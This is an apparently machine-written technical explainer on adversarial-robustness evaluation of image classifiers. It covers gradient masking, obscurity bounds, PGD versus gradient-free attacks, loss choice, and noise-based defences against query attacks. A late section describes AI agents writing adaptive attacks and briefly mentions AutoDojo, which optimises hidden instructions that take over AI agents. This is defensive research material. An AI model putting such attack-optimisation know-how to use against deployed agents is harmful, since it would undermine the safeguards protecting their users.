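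Step 4 is weaker because it reverses a statement by Athalye and colleagues. They wrote that when a defence obfuscates its gradients, black-box attacks often do better than white-box attacks. Step 4 infers obfuscated gradients from a black-box attack doing better, which is safe only if other causes of that gap are rare. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such a gap "strong evidence for gradient masking", but they also advise finding out why the white-box attack missed those images.

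### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues gave the gap a name that does not presuppose a cause. Let $L(\theta)$ be the true adversarial risk of a model with weights $\theta$. If each wrong label counts as 1 and each right label as 0, this is the share of images that have at least one misclassified input in their ball. Let $\hat L(\theta, a)$ be the measured risk, the share that attack $a$ actually gets the model to misclassify. The model's obscurity to that attack is the difference:

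$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, a)$$

The true risk is usually impossible to compute. But a second attack $b$ can't find more adversarial examples than exist, so $\hat L(\theta, b) \le L(\theta)$, and therefore

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, a) \ \ge\ \hat L(\theta, b) - \hat L(\theta, a)$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy under $a$ minus the accuracy under $b$. In the opening example, the model's obscurity to PGD is at least 40 percentage points. If $b$ does worse than $a$, the bound is negative and gives no information.

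An upper bound on obscurity requires a proof of robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested one MNIST network with a proof that its accuracy is at least 93.32% under any attack within the perturbation bound. The best of the paper's three gradient attacks left accuracy at 94.88%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 93.97%, and all four attacks together left it at 93.96%. The network's obscurity to the best gradient attack is therefore between 0.92 and 1.56 percentage points. Although Square Attack lowered accuracy further, the gradients were clearly useful, since following them found most of the adversarial examples that exist.

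Obscurity also depends on the attack. A model with good gradients can still be highly obscure to PGD that stops too early.

### SPSA against published defences

Uesato and colleagues tested four defences that they suspected of obscurity. For each, they reproduced an attack from the original evaluation and then tried a stronger one.

| Defence | Dataset and bound | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy under it |
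|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradient steps over random draws | 1% |

SPSA produced the first two results. It attacked each defence as a whole, including the steps that backpropagation could not get through. It used a batch of 8,192 samples per step for up to 100 steps, so an image that needed all 100 steps required more than 800,000 queries. PixelDefend was so slow that the researchers tested only 100 images, but a 65-point drop is far larger than the sampling error. They also used a variant of PixelDefend that cleans images by gradient descent, so the exact figure may not apply to the original.

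In both cases the original attack was a transfer attack. For JPEG compression, the researchers ran PGD on the undefended network and submitted the resulting images to the defended one. For PixelDefend, the strongest of the original attacks took a single gradient step on the undefended network. The drop in accuracy therefore measures how much of the apparent robustness held only against a transfer attack, and is not by itself evidence about the defended model's gradients.

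The evidence for gradient masking comes from repairing the gradient attack. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative, and PixelDefend's gradients vanish over its thousands of steps. Athalye and colleagues defeated both with BPDA, which substitutes a usable approximation for the defense's gradient. If a gradient attack fails and then succeeds once its gradients are repaired, the original gradients caused the failure.

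Gradient-free search does not explain the other two results. Plain PGD broke the guided denoiser once the attack included the denoiser, as it did in Athalye and Carlini's test, whereas the original evaluation had attacked the classifier alone. For random resizing, the original attack used 21 fixed patterns, while Uesato and colleagues drew new ones during the attack.

If they had attacked the denoiser with SPSA and also reached 0%, the fall from 75% would have looked like masking, and step 4 would have led to the wrong conclusion.

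### A poor loss

PGD with the usual training loss, cross-entropy, raises $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. A high loss does not guarantee a wrong label. Suppose that on one image the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 and the other nine about 0.08 each. The loss is 1.20, but the label is still correct. On another image it gives the correct class 0.45 and a rival 0.55. The label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so the first image scores higher on PGD's objective.

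Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness. Croce and Hein write its gradient in terms of the logits $z$ as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the correct logit leads every other by 110, each rival's probability is about $10^{-48}$ or less, which is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store. Every coefficient rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is zero. Dividing all logits by ten reduces the lead to 11 and raises the closest rival's probability to about 0.00002. The predicted labels and the adversarial examples stay the same, but PGD now has a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein saw this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero until they rescaled the logits.

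Their own remedy was the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that rescaling cannot affect:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{c \neq y} z_c \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Croce and Hein used it in a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Three of their CIFAR-10 results show how much the loss can matter:

| Model's developers | Gradient attack, cross-entropy | Gradient attack, DLR | Square Attack |
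|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% |

On the first model, Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack by almost 54 points. But a gradient attack with a different loss beat both and left no image correctly classified.

Croce and Hein's main table covers 28 CIFAR-10 models with an $\ell_\infty$ bound. Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack on seven of them, and the DLR attack beat Square Attack on six of those seven. The DLR attack had more attempts because it aimed at nine target classes in turn, but an untargeted version also beat Square Attack on the same six models. In this sample, then, when a gradient-free attack beat a cross-entropy attack, a better loss was usually enough to reverse the result.

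Whether these cases count as masking depends on the definition. Croce and Hein use the term for vanishing cross-entropy gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* also calls its zero gradients masking, and reports that a modified DLR loss overcame them. The logits still had useful gradients even though the cross-entropy did not. The distinction matters because someone who reads "masked gradients" may look for a broken component in the defence when the remedy is to change one line of the attack.

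No single loss is reliable for attacking every model. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested a defence that rejects suspicious inputs and found that its accuracy was 3% under a cross-entropy attack and 68% under a DLR attack.

### Too few steps, bugs and chance

Pintor and colleagues re-examined several defences whose original evaluations had proved wrong. One was an ensemble of networks trained to differ in their predictions. Its developers had run PGD for ten steps, which left 48% accuracy, but running it for 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0%. A gradient-free attack with enough queries might have exposed the same error, but the gap between the two attacks would have come from stopping PGD early.

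They also found a bug in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the last image on the attack's path even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, this happened on 23% of the images. A query attack that stops at its first success can't lose an adversarial example this way, so the bug makes only the gradient attack look weaker.

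If the model makes random choices, step 1 needs care because a single wrong label may be luck. Athalye and colleagues guard against this by requiring ten wrong labels out of ten. An image that fools the model half the time would pass that test about once in 1,000 tries. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices to a single value and running the gradient attack again, since a second failure would show that randomness was not the obstacle.

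K-winners-take-all, Xiao and colleagues' model in the table above, is also the best example of step 4 being right. Square Attack beat the gradient attacks with either loss. The model's loss surface is so jagged that the gradient at one point reveals little about the surrounding area. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell from 67% in the original evaluation to 9%. They also fixed the bug and added steps, so the drop can't all be attributed to averaging. But the stronger attacks in Croce and Hein's test, which did not average, left accuracy much higher.

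### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients. The comparison with a black-box attack is one of them.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative attack | The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker can also send queries |
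| An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images | It could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing, even with 100,000 guesses |
| A larger bound does not raise the success rate | The larger ball contains the smaller one |

In each of these signs, an attack does worse than it should. That is evidence of obscured gradients, but a badly run attack could also produce it. Checking the third and fifth signs requires only the gradient attack itself, so it takes much less computation than a comparison that may need thousands of queries per image.

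The second sign appeared in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, where accuracy was 67% on transferred images but 80% under the white-box attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, now checks for this sign automatically and flags an entry when Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than three gradient attacks do.

In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) applied the second sign to their own defence, which trains a network with random weights to spread its sensitivity evenly over the image. On MNIST, one version kept 95.8% accuracy under PGD but only 59.8% on adversarial images transferred from another network. They took this to mean that the defence both masked gradients and improved robustness.

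The first half of that reading is sound, since PGD overestimated the model's robustness by at least 36 percentage points. The second half has little support, because accuracy on the transferred images was not a sign of robustness. An undefended network kept 57.8% accuracy on the same images, almost as much as the defended one, yet PGD cut its accuracy to 2.6%.

On CIFAR-10, white-box attacks lowered accuracy more than transferred images did, and Bender and colleagues concluded that the defence did not mask its gradients there. But their results show the fifth sign. Raising the bound from 0.015 to 0.07 lowered their best version's accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.0%, while ADV-BNN's fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. They suggest that accuracy held steady because they trained on stronger adversarial examples, but an attack that had stopped making progress would explain it at least as well.

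The signs can disagree in other ways too. Pintor and colleagues found that unbounded gradient attacks on a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues failed on three or four of ten images, which is the third sign. But Croce and Hein found that Square Attack did about seven points worse than the best gradient attack on the same model, so the second sign was absent.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the model in the opening example classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. PGD makes it misclassify 300 of those 900, which leaves 60% accuracy, while a gradient-free attack makes it misclassify 700, which leaves 20%.

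The researcher should first save the adversarial images, measure their distance from the originals again, and resubmit them. If the defence is randomised, the researcher should run each image through it at least ten more times. The researcher can then discard examples that exceed the distance limit or succeeded by chance.

The next step is to compare the attacks image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. The same two averages could come from very different results:

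| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 300 | 150 |
| Only the gradient-free attack succeeds | 400 | 550 |
| Only PGD succeeds | 0 | 150 |
| Neither succeeds | 200 | 50 |
| Accuracy when either success counts | 20% | 5% |

In case A, PGD flipped no image that the gradient-free attack missed, so the 400 images PGD missed are the ones to study. They might, for example, be the images on which the model is most confident, which would suggest that the cross-entropy gradient is vanishing. In case B, the gradient-free attack also missed 150 images that PGD flipped, so both attacks could be improved, and PGD alone overstates the model's robust accuracy by at least 55 percentage points.

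Uesato and colleagues made this comparison for an adversarially trained network that they did not suspect of masking gradients. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, or two in 1,000, which is far fewer than 400.

One measurement then shows whether PGD failed because of its search or its loss. For each image on which PGD failed, the researcher computes PGD's loss at the adversarial example that the gradient-free attack found. If that example scores better than PGD's final image, the search failed because of its steps or its gradients. If PGD's final image scores better but is still classified correctly, the problem is the loss.

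After that, the researcher can change PGD in one respect at a time and see which change brings its accuracy down to about 20%:

| Change to PGD | Likely cause if the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Return any adversarial image found along the way | A bug in the attack |
| Double the steps, vary the step size, add random starts | An attack that had not converged |
| Use the same margin loss as the gradient-free attack | A poor loss |
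| Average gradients over the defence's random choices | Random gradients |
| Replace a suspect component on the backward pass, as in BPDA | Shattered or vanishing gradients |

Only the last two rows indicate a defence that obfuscates its gradients. The first three indicate a problem with the attack, though the third can also occur when a model's overconfidence makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Several causes can be present at once, as with k-winners-take-all, so a change that helps only partly is worth keeping while trying the next.

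In their paper, Li and colleagues did not run such tests on the large gaps between NATTACK and the white-box attacks on ADV-GAN and ADV-BNN, so the cause of those gaps remains uncertain. If no change closes the gap in the invented example, its cause is also unknown, but the model's robust accuracy is still at most 20%.

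## Why surviving a gradient-free attack does not prove robustness

Conversely, when a gradient-free attack does worse than PGD, researchers often conclude that the defence does not mask its gradients and that its measured robustness is real. *REGroup* (2020), which combines the rankings of several classifiers, draws this conclusion from tests with SPSA and two other gradient-free attacks. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) gave four gradient-free attacks twice the usual bound and treated their poor results as proof that its defence was no more vulnerable to them. Two of the four attacks only added random noise, and a third kept the best of 100 noise samples.

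*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that black-box attacks lowered its defence's accuracy less than white-box attacks did, and says this confirms "there is no issue of gradient masking". On MNIST, Square Attack beat 500-step PGD against most of the defences compared, which is normally a sign of gradient masking, yet the paper cites its Square Attack results as evidence against masking.

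Surviving a gradient-free attack does not prove robustness because an attack's success rate gives only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. If the gradient-free attack finds fewer adversarial examples than PGD, the best lower bound is still the one from PGD, and the true risk could be higher.

PGD and score-based attacks can both fail on a vulnerable model. For example, an undefended classifier can be modified to return a probability of 1 for its top class and 0 for all others. Uesato and colleagues mention this as a trivial way to make a model non-differentiable without removing adversarial examples. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and a score-based attack that takes small steps gets the same scores until the label changes. But the classifier gives every image the same label as before, so all of its adversarial examples remain.

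### What a negative result is worth

A failed attack is informative if it would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable model. Let $d$ be the chance that a gradient-free attack exposes a defence that is not robust, and suppose that a robust defence always passes. By Bayes' rule, surviving the attack changes the odds that the defence is robust to

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1}{1-d}$$

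The old odds were poor. According to *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), researchers had proposed roughly 200 defences by then, and fewer than a handful were widely accepted as effective. If four in 200 is the starting point, the results are:

| Chance that the attack exposes a weak defence | Chance that a surviving defence is robust |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
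| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% |

The numbers are illustrative. A defence that isn't widely accepted may still be robust, and one built on adversarial training is more likely to be robust before any test. But the table shows that a pass is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack is very good at exposing weak defences.

### Weak attacks and noisy scores

Uesato and colleagues ran three gradient-free attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images and a bound of 2/255. The network's accuracy without attack was 75%. They allowed up to 300 steps and varied the number of samples per step, with these accuracies under attack:

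| Samples per step | SPSA | NES attack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With 256 samples per step, ZOO would have made an undefended network look robust. Even SPSA left accuracy at 29% at that setting, despite using at least 76,800 queries on an image that needed all 300 steps. The version of ZOO in this test lacked the shortcuts that Chen and colleagues used on ImageNet, such as choosing the most important coordinates. Their view that the choice of optimizer hardly matters fits the results for SPSA and the NES attack but not those for ZOO.

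An attack can also be too weak for a particular task. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) trained a network that examines an image in several steps, and used SPSA to check it for gradient masking. The attacks had to make the network output a randomly chosen label, with perturbations bounded by 16/255. SPSA succeeded on 1.9% of images, far fewer than PGD, and they took this as additional evidence that the network's robustness did not come from masked gradients.

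Zoran and colleagues' results for another network, DENOISE, show why this check could hardly have failed. SPSA also succeeded on 1.9% of images there, while PGD with 1,000 steps succeeded on 32.5%. If masking had cut PGD's success rate from 32.5% to 5%, SPSA would still have looked weaker. They say that differences between the networks under SPSA are not very informative.

Randomness in the defence can defeat both kinds of attack. Suppose that moving an image a short way in a useful direction changes the loss by 0.01, while the defence's random choices give each returned loss a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two queries then has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To reduce the noise in the average difference to 0.01, an attacker needs

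$$\left(\frac{0.71}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 5{,}000 \text{ pairs of queries}$$

for that one direction. PGD can fail for the same reason if each of its gradients comes from a single random draw. Carlini and colleagues wrote in February 2019 that randomised models were the most common cause of failure for gradient-free attacks. NATTACK later did better against such models than their warning would suggest, though its perfect score against stochastic activation pruning came from a weakened version. A flat loss can also stop both kinds of attack, as thermometer encoding probably did with ZOO.

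### Parametric noise injection

A defence can even pass all five of Athalye and colleagues' tests for masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds new random noise inside a network whenever it classifies an image. In the main version, each weight $v_i$ becomes

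$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. The network learns the factor $\alpha_i$, which sets the amount of noise, during adversarial training.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten-step PGD, starting five times per image. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 random draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, a transformer. The ResNet-50 networks used 100 ImageNet classes, and the DeiT-S networks used all 1,000. The table gives accuracy under attack.

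| Network | Bound | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under plain PGD, the noise seemed to add between 2.5 and 9.7 percentage points. With EOT, the noisy networks did worse than those without noise. Popovic and colleagues found this reversal in all 16 combinations of network, bound and noise type they tested.

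Repairing the gradients removed the apparent gain, which is strong evidence that the gain came from random gradients. It is weaker evidence that the noise makes a network less robust. Averaging over 25 draws gave the attack 25 times as many gradients, and the networks without noise were never tested against a PGD attack with that much computation. More steps might have lowered their accuracy too.

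The claim that PNI passes the checklist comes from the defence's own paper. Popovic and colleagues cite it but do not report running all five tests on their own networks, so a more thorough search might have found a warning sign. They also report no gradient-free attack, though NATTACK might have exposed the weakness because each of its samples uses a new random draw. Their results still show that a team can run the five tests, find no warning signs, and have a defence whose advantage disappears under a better gradient attack. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that this may not catch every case.

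### SPSA on adversarially trained networks

Negative results are most useful when the gradient-free attack is nearly as successful as PGD. In Uesato and colleagues' test on an adversarially trained network, SPSA came within four percentage points of PGD and succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, so PGD alone succeeded on about 4.2%. SPSA found most of the errors that PGD found, so it had a fair chance of finding others.

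Uesato and colleagues also found that PGD and SPSA ended at similar margin losses on almost every image. If the gradients had been sending PGD in the wrong direction, SPSA should have reached a much lower loss on some of them. Earlier studies strengthen this evidence because they found that PGD runs from different starting points reach similar losses, and that PGD is close to optimal on small networks. Uesato and colleagues still call their evidence "far from conclusive".

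A later test shows what such a check can miss. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used unlabelled photographs to improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attacked their best network in four ways:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| SPSA, 8,192 samples per step, 40 steps | 64.9% |
| Gradient attack, 20 steps | 63.7% |
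| PGD, 200 steps from 20 starting points | 61.1% |
| MultiTargeted, the same for each class | 56.3% |

SPSA and PGD again reached similar losses on individual images, and SPSA rarely did better. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues took this as further evidence against masking. But the MultiTargeted attack, which targets each wrong class in turn, lowered accuracy by another 4.8 points. On some of the images where only MultiTargeted had succeeded, PGD's final loss depended on where it started, which they took as a sign of masking.

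SPSA missed the problem because it optimized the same objective as PGD. Both attacks reduced the gap between the correct class and the closest incorrect class at each step. If that led PGD toward a poor target class, it could lead SPSA there too, and their final losses would agree. Targeting each incorrect class in turn avoids this. The SPSA result was therefore good evidence that a better attack would not reduce the network's accuracy to near zero, but it could not rule out an error of five points.

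### Consistent results in a malware detector

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, rely on a broader version of the argument. Their detector classifies programs from 2,381 numerical features. To measure its uncertainty, it runs the network ten times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. When uncertainty is high, it rounds the features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second classifier. These are some of the attack success rates they report:

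| Attack | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradient | 37.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | Gradient | 35.2% |
| BPDA with EOT | Gradient, adapted to the defence | 31.5% |
| Square Attack | Score-based | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump | Label-only | 18.7% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that such consistent results indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". But similar success rates can also mean that the same features of a defence hinder all of the attacks. Here, rounding makes the loss flat in places and the random neurons make the scores noisy, and both effects hinder gradient-based and query-based attacks.

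The adapted attack did worse than two attacks that ignored the defence, although it should have been the strongest. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the Carlini and Wagner attack, so 31.5% is too low for an adaptive attacker. The adapted attack used at most 50 queries per program, which suggests it stopped too early.

The researchers suggest that the defence does particularly well against the Carlini and Wagner attack because rounding disrupts the gradients, which would be gradient masking. However, their figures do not show that it does particularly well against this attack. The defence reduced the attack's success rate by 48.8%, less than for any other gradient attack they tested.

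They also argue that rounding creates a region around each input in which small changes have no effect. At the coarsest setting, four bits, each value on a 0-to-255 scale is rounded to the nearest multiple of 16, and they give the radius of this region as 8. That radius is correct only for a value at the centre of a step. For example, 7 rounds to 0 and 9 rounds to 16, so changing the input by 2 can change the rounded value by 16.

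The gradient-free tests were probably weak. Square Attack works well on images partly because convolutional networks are sensitive to coloured squares, but a list of program features has no spatial layout. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also capped the attack at 5,000 queries, while Carlini and colleagues say black-box attacks on images can need more than 100,000. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report no gradient-free results for the undefended detector, so we cannot tell whether Square Attack would have worked even without the defence.

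Separate averages also don't show how many programs at least one attack can disguise. The combined success rate could be anywhere from 37.2%, if the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on every program that Square Attack did, to 61.5%, if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different programs. The defence may still provide some protection, but consistent averages can't establish how much.

### Evaluation guidance and AutoAttack

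Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack that uses scores and one that uses only labels. But they describe the items on their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences would satisfy every item, while some of the strongest, including adversarial training, do not. They mainly advise working out which attack could defeat the particular defence and then trying it.

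They also suggest testing any new attack on models that are known to be broken or have been deliberately broken. The same test can show whether an attack's failure is evidence of robustness. For the malware detector, a researcher could add the rounding and random neurons to a network with known adversarial examples, then run Square Attack on it. If Square Attack failed there too, its failure against the real defence would be no evidence that the detector is robust.

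Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in a 2020 paper. They also argued that attackers learn more from a defence's code than from its published description, which can be inaccurate. This is a reason to study how a defence works before choosing an attack, even one that needs only scores.

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks, takes much of the choice away from the researcher. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it, the set has four main parts:

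- an untargeted version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size;
- a targeted version that uses the DLR loss;
- FAB, a targeted gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, the only one of the four that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack's fixed settings prevent the developers of a defence from choosing weak ones, by accident or on purpose. Its use of different losses and a random search makes a single fault less likely to stop every attack. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. But AutoAttack does not adapt to a new defence because its settings are fixed, and Square Attack can fail for any of the reasons above.

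AutoAttack does not protect an evaluation from mistakes in the code. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of code, although Sabre's developers had listed AutoAttack among their five kinds of attack. When questioned, they replied that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model, which covered only white-box attacks that use gradients. This exclusion makes little sense, because an attacker who has the model can also query it. It also contradicts their use of AutoAttack, whose standard version includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

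Attack software can also be faulty. *AttackBench* (2024) compared gradient attacks from different libraries and found errors that stopped some of them from running properly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of recent robustness research, cites work that links failures of diffusion-based defences to incorrect gradients. These defences use an image generator to remove adversarial changes before classification. The review also cites evidence of masking in networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, so such training does not always prevent masking. The review leaves open which tests should be mandatory.

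### Adaptive attacks written by AI agents

NATTACK appealed to researchers partly because it spared them the expert work of adapting a gradient attack to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that, for most image defences, the best approach was for a person to write and run attack code specific to that defence. If AI agents can write that code easily, avoiding the work is less of an advantage.

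*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could break image defences. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course for researchers. An agent received the code and had to produce adversarial images within the usual bounds. A defence counted as broken if the agent reduced its accuracy to less than half its original value.

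Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises, or 75%, but only about 13% of the published implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published ones, or about 21%. The agent worked in four steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show where it got stuck:

| Step | Defences on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and return scores | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
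| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a multi-step gradient attack | 11 |

When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps but did not make progress, and it never found the right repair. In one case, an agent replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable component with the sum of the image's pixels. Gradient-free attacks are most useful in this situation. They only require a defence that runs, so the agent could have tried one on all 31 defences it got running. Carlini, Rando and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free optimization alone can break many defences, though they expect white-box attacks to do better in the end.

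Many of the agents' failures were unrelated to robustness. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. Those failures do not show that the defences are robust.

Newer agents did better in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and that the strongest group of agents broke 37%. These models are now well behind the best available, so the figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

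Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve hidden instructions that take over AI agents, and it beat four earlier adaptive attacks against nearly every defence tested. Neither result concerns image classifiers, but both weaken the case for relying on one fixed attack. On *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so a researcher can afford to run a gradient-free attack first and also have an agent look for a weakness specific to the defence.

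A failed automated attack is no more conclusive than any other failed attack. *APEX* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, reports that AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks in one setting. The paper excludes that setting from its adaptive stress tests because the attack added too little pressure to assess the defence's robustness.

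## Defences that distort the scores attackers see

Some defences specifically target score-based attacks by altering the scores a classifier returns while leaving its decisions almost unchanged. An attacker who compares the scores of two nearby images then learns little about which is closer to being misclassified, or reaches the wrong conclusion. NATTACK, the NES attack and Square Attack all rely on such score differences, just as white-box attacks rely on the gradients that earlier defences disrupted.

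A defence that distorts the scores without changing any predicted label removes no adversarial examples. It can still make them much harder to find, by adding randomness to the scores or reshaping them according to a fixed rule.

Another approach leaves the scores unchanged and tries to detect the attack. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) looks for near-duplicate queries, because a query attack has to submit many slightly altered copies of one image and ordinary users rarely do. It stores a short fingerprint of each query, designed so that similar images have largely matching fingerprints, and rejects a query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one. The same method applies to label-only attacks, because they also submit similar images.

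### Random noise on the image

The simplest of these defences adds random noise to each image before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that even slight noise neutralised most query attacks and barely reduced accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the strength of this defence, which they call RND, depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the attacker's.

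Suppose the attacker moves an image by $\mu u$, where $u$ is standard normal noise, and compares the loss before and after. The defender adds separate noise, $\nu v_1$ and $\nu v_2$, to the two queries. If the loss is linear nearby, with gradient $g$, the attacker sees a change of

$$\mu\, g\cdot u + \nu\, g\cdot(v_1 - v_2)$$

The first term is the signal and the second is the defender's noise. The chance that the noise gives the observed change the wrong sign is

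$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + 2\nu^2}}$$

With $\nu = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.001$, the sign is wrong 49% of the time, so the comparison is barely better than chance. The error rate falls to 30% with $\mu = 0.02$ and to 9% with $\mu = 0.1$.

An attacker can therefore respond by sampling more widely. When both kinds of noise had a width of 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10 images, and Qin and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of small noise. But sampling very widely makes the slope estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, widening the attack's noise from 0.01 to 0.05 increased its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

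They did not test NATTACK. For a mid-grey colour value, its samples have a standard deviation of about 0.026 after clipping. The NES attack's original sampling is much narrower, so noise of 0.02 should hinder NATTACK less than it hinders NES.

### Averaging repeated answers

The attacker can also submit each image $k$ times and average the answers. This divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$ but multiplies the number of queries by $k$, so halving the noise takes four times as many queries. Averaging ten answers per image would raise NATTACK's average of 238 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 2,380, if the attack otherwise worked as before.

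Qin and colleagues tested averaging on CIFAR-10 with $\nu = 0.02$. These are the attacks' failure rates:

| Attack | Query limit | No averaging | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES attack | 10,000 × number of answers | 48.4% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| NES attack | 10,000 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Square Attack | 10,000 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |

Under a fixed limit, averaging helped Square Attack much more than the NES attack. This is probably because Square Attack accepts or rejects each change based on one comparison, so a single noisy answer can cause a wrong decision. The NES attack already combines many noisy answers in each round, so repeating a query helps it little more than trying a new random direction would.

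Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has a limited effect even with unlimited repeats, because their upper bound on the attack's error does not fall to zero. But *Dashed Line Defense* points out that proving an attack must be slow would require a lower bound.

RND looked much weaker once the sampling width and number of repeats were tuned for each attack. On a CIFAR-10 network, the NES attack then failed on 5% of images and Square Attack on 11.6%, compared with 1% and 2% without the defence. The noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 96.6% to 93.6%. RND worked better with adversarial training, where larger noise raised Square Attack's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0%.

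### Random scaling of the logits

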